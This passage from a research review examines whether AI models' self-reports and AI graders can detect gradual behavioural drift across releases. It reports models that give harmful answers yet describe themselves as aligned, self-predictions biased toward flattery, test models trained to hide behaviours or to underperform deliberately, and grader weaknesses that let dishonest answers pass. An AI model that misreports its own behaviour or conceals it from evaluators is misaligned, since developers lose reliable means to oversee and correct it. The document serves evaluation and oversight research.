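To measure harmfulness, the team gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or dangerous advice. For each prompt, they sampled ten answers, scored them with GPT-4.1 and kept only the worst score. For the self-reports, they asked each model about traits such as whether it was good or evil, honest or dishonest, harmless or harmful. The model answered by choosing a word, giving a number or picking a point on a scale. In a fourth format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The self-report prompts contained no examples of the model's own behaviour.

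The averages below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Trained on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then trained on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Trained on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then trained on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

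This was an easy test because the changes were much larger than slow drift would produce. Even a crude self-report can separate a harmless model from one that scores 0.71. If the differences between the models had been a tenth as large and the self-reports just as noisy, a correlation of 0.79 would have fallen to about 0.13. The 15 models also came from only three originals, so they provide less evidence than 15 unrelated models would.

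The partly repaired trivia models are closer to what a developer faces, and their self-reports were misleading. Correct answers undid 44% of the increase in harmfulness but 83% of the increase in self-assessed harmfulness. A developer who relied on the self-reports would have thought the repair was nearly complete, even though the models were still about six times as harmful as the originals on this scale.

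### Harmful models that described themselves as safe

Two months later, a study with one of the same researchers found that the match between behaviour and self-report depends on how a model became harmful. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of harmful data. They showed each model descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked it 150 times which it resembled more.

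| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were among the most harmful of the six, yet they chose the aligned description every time.

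Most of them also failed to recognise their own worst answers. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its real answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The security and legal models showed the same pattern. The model trained on financial advice did the opposite, picking 99% of its very harmful answers and doing no better than chance with its harmless ones.

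The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weckauff and colleagues also used the graded self-assessment from the GPT-4.1 experiment. The three models that called themselves aligned scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on it, up from 0.04 before the harmful training. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36. An either-or question can hide a partial shift, because a model that has moved a third of the way towards "misaligned" may still choose "aligned" every time. Comparing the graded scores with the original model's would have given a developer good reason to investigate all three.

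A graded score can also rise when behaviour hasn't changed. In another experiment, Weckauff and colleagues trained models first on 600 conversations in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful answers about as often.

One explanation for these results is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, and that harmful training makes it behave like a malicious one. A malicious character would describe itself as malicious, so the model could give an accurate self-report without access to its own workings. On this account, training on insecure code or legal advice changes how the model acts without fully changing the character it describes. Slow drift might have the same effect, since a model that becomes slightly less honest at each release could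 still describe itself as the same helpful assistant.

### Whose behaviour does a self-report describe?

A self-report can be right about AI models in general without revealing anything about the model that gives it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine behavioural evaluations and 12 model set-ups from six companies. Each evaluation measured the rate of a behaviour in each of many situations. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, with each academic subject treated as a situation. The researchers also asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

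They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If models know something about themselves in particular, their predictions about themselves should be more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation; asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation; asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
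| Exact test questions; asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions; asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions; other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself never gave better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. Showing a model the exact test questions improved its predictions, but those predictions matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). The largest models did not do detectably better, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

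Asking about the model itself made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Some models denied the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject. A prediction that stays at 0% however much the behaviour changes can't reveal drift.

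These correlations measure how accurately a model reports where it misbehaves, not whether it can report that its behaviour has changed since the last version. A constant flattering bias in the self-reports would cancel out when a developer compares two versions. But if the self-reports mostly describe AI assistants in general, there is little reason to expect them to change when one company's model drifts.

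Comparing different models is somewhat like comparing versions of one model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to each of 25 models 30 times. He also had 151 people and three AI graders rate samples of the models' behaviour. The human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, but the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The self-reports were extremely consistent across runs, so noise does not explain the weak correlation.

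Results for one trait suggest that AI graders can be an unreliable check on self-reports. Self-reports of responsiveness, meaning how well a model engages with and adapts to the user, correlated at 0.53 with AI graders' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests). If it is real, a model and a grader can share a mistaken view of good behaviour, and their agreement will then seem to confirm the self-report.

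### Self-knowledge that goes out of date

Developers can train a model to describe its behaviour more accurately, but the training may also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how readily four models agreed with statements, then fine-tuned each on records of its own behaviour. All four became better at predicting themselves, but their tendency to agree also shifted, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the trained Llama was partly describing its behaviour from before the fine-tuning.

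Their figures for Llama only partly support this. As the paper labels them, the trained model's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with the old behaviour in its training data (0.74). But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the rates, so the model could have ranked the topics correctly while still giving out-of-date rates.

A clearer case comes from training models to judge their own abilities. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. They first recorded which questions each model could solve, then used those results as training labels. When they trained Qwen3-4B on science questions with only these labels, it lost about four fifths of its ability to solve them. Yet its self-assessments matched the original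 labels more closely as training went on, so the model was learning to describe abilities it had mostly lost.

Reinforcement learning largely avoided this. It rewarded correct decisions about whether to attempt a question, and the models kept about 100% of their original performance on average. Yang and colleagues could distinguish the two outcomes because they retested every model's abilities after training. A developer who scores self-reports against old results could mistake an outdated description for an accurate one.

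The improvement may also be narrow. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own answer to a given prompt, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But when they asked how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations, the average correlation for its self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Slow drift is a change in how often a model behaves in certain ways across many situations, so a model could be good at predicting its next answer and still miss the drift.

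### Do models know what they can do?

Self-reports about ability are easier to check than self-reports about values, because many tasks have a right answer. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives itself an 80% chance. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, calculate a calibration gap:

G = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct.

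A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and most studies find one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its chance. Long tasks can produce much larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), some AI agents predicted 77% success and achieved 22%. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through a long task had an average confidence of 77%, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

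Confidence is a poor warning sign if it stays high when the model is wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six leading companies gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. In five of the six models compared in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), higher confidence did not mean that an answer was more likely to be right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

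Some recent models do much better. On the 200 questions in ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about as well calibrated as a human volunteer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that some models in its June 2026 group were overconfident by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was off by only 0.1 points.

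But calibration does not improve steadily with each release. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in ConfidenceBench and by far the worst calibrated of all 15 models. Barkan and colleagues found that newer models were generally no better at telling which tasks they could solve. Successive Claude models did improve, but the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks.

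A change in stated confidence can therefore reflect a change in ability, a change in calibration, or both. Suppose an old version expects to get 90% of its answers right and gets 80%, while a new version expects 80% and gets 76%. Confidence has fallen by 10 points, of which 4 reflect a loss of ability and 6 reflect better calibration. If calibration had worsened instead, confidence could have stayed at 90% or risen while ability fell.

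Asking models about effort or ability may work better than asking about confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate how much effort a task would take and how able they were to do it. These ratings usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, and the effort ratings were less overoptimistic.

A tester can also use a model's choices to test its self-knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or leave it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible. A model with accurate self-knowledge should hand over the questions it tends to get wrong. Many recent models did this to some extent, even after he controlled for obvious signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length. The effect was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3,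 but newer models generally did better. This method doesn't rely on self-descriptions, which can be flattering, but training can affect the choices too. OpenAI's models usually avoided handing questions over, even to a stronger teammate.

### Adapters that make a model describe its changes

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter across all the copies so that each copy would describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached. Finally, they trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

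The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to behave in worrying ways and not to admit it. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, so those models contained information about their behaviour that ordinary questions did not bring out.

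The adapter's main problem is false alarms, as it often reports behaviours from its training examples in models that don't have them. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers for two models that deliberately underperform on tests, but also in 15.8% of answers for misaligned models that don't.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviours that were already present in the model they built the adapter from. The adapter described these in only 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviours came from later fine-tuning. The adapter may therefore be worse at reporting inherited habits than newly acquired ones. A company that builds a new adapter for each release could miss a habit that grows a little each time.

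Shenoy and colleagues implanted the behaviours deliberately, whereas drift is an unintended side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B or Gemma 3 12B for many purposes. An AI grader scored how far each model complied with 1,523 harmful requests, and the team compared the scores with those of the original model. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud or cyberattacks.

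The table shows how often each method was right about models it had not seen in training. The team designed the new adapter, which processes the original model's activity separately from the change that fine-tuning produced. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

| | Qwen, familiar areas | Gemma, familiar areas | Qwen, new areas | Gemma, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
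| No adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter did much better, but it beat always giving the most common answer by only 1 to 8 percentage points. In new areas, the standard adapter did worse than that strategy.

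The adapters also depend on the AI grader, whose scores decided which answers counted as correct, so they are not an independent check on it. If the grader misses a subtle kind of harm, an adapter trained on its labels will learn to report no change, and a test with the same grader will mark that report as right. The adapters' longer written reports have a similar weakness, because one AI model wrote the reference descriptions and another judged the results.

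It would also be hard to use one adapter for a long series of releases, because these adapters work on models fine-tuned from the same original. A version pre-trained from scratch would need a new adapter, and a difference between two versions' reports might then come from their adapters.

### How far the likeness to patients goes

Testing a model that misreports its behaviour raises some of the same problems as testing a patient who has lost awareness of their decline. Both can give consistent but wrong answers, so asking again doesn't help. Their errors often make them look better than they are. An outsider may also know more about their behaviour than they do. When Blandfort and Pawar gave each model a record of its past behaviour, a separate model with the same record predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 compared with 0.19).

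The causes are different. On the "petrified self" account, a patient's self-image is out of date but was once roughly accurate. Language models show little sign of having a comparable picture of their past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. A model may therefore never have had the self-knowledge that a patient loses.

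Another difference is that many patients become less aware as their illness gets worse, whereas the GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful when they became more harmful. Nobody has shown that a model's awareness fades as its behaviour declines. For small behavioural changes, the more likely problem is that the self-report stays the same.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides the closest parallel to a model whose self-description is out of date. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated preferences about features such as price and noise. Early in training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82. But when the researchers asked how much weight each feature carried, its answers correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. After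 three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers had never trained the model to describe the preferences.

Self-description therefore lagged behind behaviour but later caught up, which rarely happens in dementia. A developer could release a version during the lag, after its behaviour has changed but before its self-description has. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but their self-descriptions never caught up. The lag may not be general, because a Gemma model of similar size did not show it. Preferences held on behalf of fictional characters may also work differently from a model's own values.

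In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) damaged models slightly by storing their weights with fewer bits, then asked the models whether anything was wrong with them. The answers did not reliably reveal the damage, although a probe could detect it inside the models almost perfectly. Some patients become more aware of a disability when they watch a video of themselves, but showing the models their own writing had no such effect, probably because the writing contained almost no trace of the damage. A classifier could identify the number of bits from the writing just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

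The parallel with anosognosia is weaker than the title suggests. People with anosognosia don't notice that they can't remember things or can't move an arm, but even healthy people can't sense the state of their own brain cells. A model that can't tell how many bits its weights use is more like a healthy person in this respect. A closer parallel would be a damaged model that doesn't notice it now gets more answers wrong.

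Models seem to have some limited access to their internal states. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey, who inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The model reported the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in the control trials. But detecting a pattern someone just inserted is a different task for a model from detecting a drop in its own honesty since the last release.

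### Tracking the gap between report and behaviour

A self-report is not a substitute for a behavioural test, but the difference between the two is worth measuring. Like the discrepancy score for patients, it shows how far the description departs from an outside measurement:

gap = rate the model predicts for itself − rate measured in a test.

In this invented example, a developer shows each version the honesty test and asks what share of the questions it would answer honestly:

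| Version | Predicted | Measured | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 90% | +3 |
| 2 | 93% | 88% | +5 |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | +9 |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | +3 |

By version 3, the model's honesty score has fallen by 5 points while it rates itself slightly higher, so its self-reports have become less trustworthy. At version 4, the gap between its self-rating and its honesty score returns to its original size, but only because the model now rates itself lower, and its honesty has not recovered. The developer needs to keep the honesty score, the self-rating and the gap, because someone who saw only the gap would think the problem had gone away.

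The gap between a model's predicted and measured behaviour is no better than the behavioural test at detecting a loss of honesty. If the measured change has a standard error of 0.95 points and the change in the prediction has an independent error of 0.5, the change in the gap has a standard error of 1.07. The smallest change it could reliably detect would be 3.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the behavioural test. The gap measures a different kind of drift, in how well the model describes itself. This matters for behaviour that is too rare or expensive to test directly, because a developer may have little evidence besides the model's self-reports. A small gap on one trait does not guarantee a small gap on another, since the self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar trained into their models mostly failed to carry over to other behaviours.

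Both versions should answer the same self-report questions in several formats, including graded ones. Asking the same version twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. It also helps to ask each version about AI agents in general. If the newer version's predictions are more optimistic by the same amount for itself and for other agents, the model's general view of AI has probably changed, and the shift is weak evidence about the model itself.

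A new admission of bad behaviour is a reason to run more tests, although training can make a model more self-critical without making it behave worse. A denial is very weak evidence of good behaviour, because models that gave harmful answers to more than 90% of questions still described themselves as aligned. The gap between a model's description of itself and its measured behaviour also depends on the grader that scores the behavioural test. Switching to a stricter grader will widen the gap even if the model's behaviour and self-description haven't changed.

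## What can be done when the grader changes too?

Developers have good reasons to replace a grader, since newer models are often more accurate and companies withdraw old ones. When developers do so, they need to separate the change in the grader from any change in the model being graded.

### Grading both versions with both graders

The simplest remedy is a crossed comparison, in which the old and new graders each score the answers of both versions. In this invented example, a developer has stored 1,000 answers to its honesty test from each version. The table shows the percentage that each grader marks as honest:

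| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| New grader | 94 | 90 | −4 |
| Difference between graders | +4 | +4 | |

The developer's dashboard shows only two of these scores. The old grader gave the old version 90% when that version came out, and the new grader now gives the new version 90%, so honesty seems unchanged. But the new version scores 4 points lower than the old one under either grader. The loss doesn't appear on the dashboard because the new grader is 4 points more lenient.

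The developer needs only the stored answers for this, not the old model. If the old grader is no longer available, the developer can still score both sets of answers with the new one and find the 4-point loss, but can't check whether the old grader would have shown the same loss.

If the old grader is still available, it should also rescore the old answers. If the new score differs from the original 90% by more than noise, the grader has changed while keeping the same name, as GPT-4o seems to have done between May and June.

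The two graders may disagree about how much the model has changed. Suppose the new grader gives both versions 94%, while the old one still finds a 4-point loss. The new version may bluff in a new way that the new grader misses. Or the old grader may mistake the new version's style, such as its shorter answers, for bluffing. Averaging the two results would give a 2-point loss, which is wrong in both cases.

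The developer should first check that the change in disagreement between the graders is larger than noise. If the graders disagree on 6% of the old version's answers and 10% of the new version's, the 4-point increase has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. People can then read the 100 or so answers from the new version on which the graders disagree, without knowing which grader gave which grade. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because both graders may have made the same mistake.

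Graders can disagree widely. In Guo's test of two Opus versions, one grader's scores showed a fall more than twice as large as the other's, and without some outside standard, we can't treat either figure as the size of the change.

### Rescoring old exam papers

Exam boards have long had this problem with human raters, who can become stricter or more lenient over the years. A common check is to mix answers from an earlier year into the current batch and see whether today's raters give them the same scores. The old answers haven't changed, so any consistent difference comes from the raters. If raters now score last year's essays 3 points lower, a 3-point fall in this year's average is not evidence that students write worse.

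Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the methods of educational testing to AI graders. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. They included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company:

| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
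| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores fall by about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing had stayed the same. The newer grader was stricter in three cases and more lenient in two, so a developer can't assume that newer graders are stricter.

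Developers often choose a grader by checking how well its scores correlate with human scores, but this check would have missed the largest of these changes. The correlation was slightly higher for Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) than for Sonnet 4.5 (0.51). Correlation shows whether a grader ranks essays in roughly the same order as people do, so it stays the same if the grader takes 133 points off every essay.

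Rescoring a few old essays works much better. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, the 19-point change, took about 100. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable partway through the study, when its provider restricted access. A developer can avoid losing a grader by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy.

Rescored answers can also help correct later scores. After the switch to Sonnet 4.6, a correction based on 100 essays with human scores was enough to remove the false decline on average, although a single correction could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

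Detecting slow drift requires more precision than this. If the developer in the first example estimated the new grader's leniency from 200 old answers, the estimate would be 4 points with a standard error of about 1.7. That is too uncertain to use as a correction when the drift may be only 4 points. Grading both versions with the same grader is better, because the developer doesn't need to know how lenient it is.

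### When a single correction is not enough

A new grader may also be stricter with some answers and more lenient with others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied three updates to open-weight graders, using several hundred machine learning research proposals. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified flaws in them.

In the simplest case, the update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, the new grader gave higher scores to weak, average and strong proposals, by about a third of a standard deviation overall. Subtracting a constant would largely correct the average score, but not the scores of individual proposals.

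Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the grader barely changed the average score, but Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. In a crossed comparison, the two graders would therefore give different estimates of how much a model had improved or declined. Gemma 4 was probably the better judge, because the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals was almost four times as large as Gemma 3's. So when graders disagree, the new one may be detecting differences in quality that the old one missed.

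The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 made the grader's scores nearly useless for this task, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. This failure is particularly dangerous for detecting drift, because such a grader would give almost any two versions the same average, which the developer might mistake for stability.

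Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem, and the same grader could still tell good from bad when reviewing code. A grader that works on one test may therefore fail on another, or with a different prompt.

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader before using it. In about 200 gradings, it scores 48 fixed proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and the rest are ordinary. The developer then checks three things in order:

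- If more than half the scores are the same, or the grader can't separate sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer should not use it.
- If the ranking has changed by more than it does when one grader scores the proposals twice, the developer should rescore old work with the new grader or keep the old one.
- If only the average has moved, a correction may be enough.

A small set shows that a grader has changed more reliably than it shows how much. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 proposals but by 0.73 on a larger set. For Gemma, the 48 proposals overstated the change, giving 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the larger set.

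### Tracing an alarm to the model or the grader

Some developers monitor a product continuously by having an AI grader score its answers. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell which.

The main monitor uses two graders to save money. A cheap one scores every answer, and a more expensive one scores 30% of them to correct the cheap one's errors. An anytime-valid test raises an alarm if quality falls on any of several criteria and topics.

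Li adds a second anytime-valid test, based on an anchor set of 200 answers with fixed human scores. After every five new answers, the expensive grader also rescores one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader, not from a decline in the product.

The second test bets on whether this gap has changed. To look for a stricter grader, it updates an imaginary account of $1 as follows:

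new account = old account × [1 + λ(b − g)].

Here g is the gap between the grader's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and b is the average of g at the start. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the grader becomes stricter, g tends to fall below b and the account grows. A second account uses the opposite bet, so it tends to grow if the grader becomes more lenient. With five criteria, there are ten accounts. The alarm sounds when any of them reaches $100, which keeps the total false alarm rate to at most 10%.

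A simple rule then assigns the alarm:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is no change.
- If the anchor test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the grader changed, unless the main alarm came more than 300 answers earlier.
- If the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test stays silent for the next 300 answers, the verdict is that the product changed.

The wait matters because a stricter grader lowers the scores of both new answers and anchors, so both tests will eventually raise an alarm. If the main test raises its alarm much earlier, the rule will wrongly attribute the change to the product.

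Li demonstrated this by making the grader much stricter and shortening the wait to 50 answers. With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five answers, the anchor test reacted after about 120 answers, and the rule correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 answers, the test took about 420 answers to react, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs. Sampling more answers speeds up the main test, so it also requires rescoring anchors more often or waiting longer.

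The other experiments used real changes of grader. Each run had 1,200 answers, with the change after 300. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash triggered the anchor alarm in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 answers. Two of these alarms seem to have sounded before the change, since another of Li's tables counts only 97% of them as detections. On a second data set, of summaries, the test detected the change in 50 of 60 runs.

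The rule never attributed this change to the product, partly because the main test detects only falling scores and a more lenient grader raises them. For the same reason, a lenient grader can hide a real decline from the main test, as in the first example. The anchor alarm would then be the only warning.

A stricter grader is a harder test of the rule. Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt, which reduced its scores on four of the five criteria. The rule gave the correct verdict in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 answers, and in 91 with a wait of 50. On the summaries, where the scores fell further, the rule was correct in every run with the longer wait.

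However, the product had also become worse in half of those 120 runs. Li still counts "the grader changed" as the correct verdict for them, because nobody can trust the main alarm until someone has checked the grader. That is sensible, but in 53 of the 110 runs with correct verdicts, a real decline was left to be found later. A verdict that the grader changed should therefore lead to a crossed comparison, not to dismissing the alarm.

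The usual alternative, which Li describes as a rolling test, compares the average of recent scores with the baseline at a 5% threshold each time a new score arrives. It raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 2 of 60 runs for the anchor test.

Li's test combines all topics, so it could miss a grader that changed only in how it scores code, for example. A developer who suspects this would need more anchors about code and a separate test for them.

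### Do a frozen grader's errors cancel out?

A frozen grader keeps the same weights, prompt and settings across all comparisons. Kaplan argues that such a grader doesn't have to be more capable than the model it grades, or even very accurate. If it makes the same errors before and after a change, those errors cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

This is only partly true, as a little algebra shows. Let p be the true share of honest answers. Suppose the grader marks a share s of the honest answers as honest, and also a share f of the dishonest ones. Then

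observed score = s·p + f·(1 − p),

and if s and f stay the same from version 1 to version 2,

observed change = (s − f) × (p₂ − p₁).

If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, its errors make a real change look smaller but don't produce one where none exists. For example, if a grader flags 95% of the answers that show a behaviour and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't, a true fall of 4 points appears as a fall of 3. Kaplan's grader for medical advice labelled every correct answer as safe but caught only 77% of the harmful ones, so a 10-point rise in harmful advice would have appeared as 7.7 points.

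If the grader can't distinguish the two kinds of answer, s equals f and no change will show. Kaplan acknowledges that a frozen grader can't detect a change that lies entirely in its blind spot.

The argument fails altogether if f changes. Suppose true honesty falls from 90% to 86%, but the new version's dishonest answers are more convincing, so the same grader accepts 50% of them instead of 20%. The observed score then rises from 87.5% to 88.7%, even though the model has become less honest.

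Kaplan cites his null tests as direct evidence that a grader's errors cancel. But both samples in a null test have the same style and the same kinds of mistake, so the test can't show whether the errors still cancel when style or content changes, as it usually does between releases.

There is good evidence that graders' errors depend on what they are grading:

- Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, all nine combinations of base model and training method were less accurate when they graded newer, stronger models.
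- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understate that of stronger ones. A series of versions that overtakes a frozen grader could therefore seem to improve less than it has.
- *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that every grader it tested gave different average scores in different languages. A version that replies in the user's language more often could gain or lose points for that reason alone.

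In Singh's study, part of the drop in accuracy may have come from stronger models making mistakes that are harder to spot. But retraining the graders on newer answers always helped, by as much as 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training also contributed. The retrained graders were about as good as the old ones at judging old answers. This suggests that a developer should replace its grader when a better one becomes available. It can then use the new grader to rescore the stored answers of every earlier version, and keep it fixed until the next replacement.

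To check whether a grader's errors have changed, people can label a random sample of answers from each version. The developer then subtracts the change in the grader's average error:

corrected change = change reported by the grader − change in its average error.

If the grader gives both versions the same honesty score, but that score is 1 point too high for the old version and 5 points too high for the new one, the corrected scores show a 4-point drop in honesty.

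This correction can take a lot of labels. If people and the grader disagree on 7% of answers, 300 labels per version would give it a standard error of about 2 points. Reducing that to 1.2 points takes about 1,000 labels per version, which is every answer in a 1,000-question test. The grader saves work only when it makes few mistakes or when the test is much larger than the labelled sample.

### Graders that share the model's mistakes

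Developers often use one of their own models as the grader, and it may have learned from much of the same data as the model it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble each other, but the correlation remained after the study controlled for accuracy.

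One reason is that a grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that graders gave especially generous scores to less accurate models from their own provider.

A grader's constant preference for answers like its own would mostly cancel out in a comparison of two versions, unless one version resembles the grader more than the other does. For example, a new version trained on the grader's answers may score higher without being any better. Zhang and Yang cite a study by Dawei Li and colleagues (2025), who call this problem preference leakage.

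Training data can also pass a trait from one model to another, as happened with OpenAI's goblin habit. A grader trained on the same answers as the model might have scored the habit as normal. The risk is greatest when a developer updates the model and the grader together, because both may acquire the same fault and the test will then miss it.

A second grader from another company is only a limited check on the first, because the two can make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between graders' errors when they compared pairs of answers. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). But it was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

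Suppose two graders are each wrong about 10% of answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same answer 1% of the time. This rises to 4.8% with a correlation of 0.42, and to 1.6% with a correlation of 0.07. Two leading models could therefore agree on a wrong verdict about three times as often as a mixed pair.

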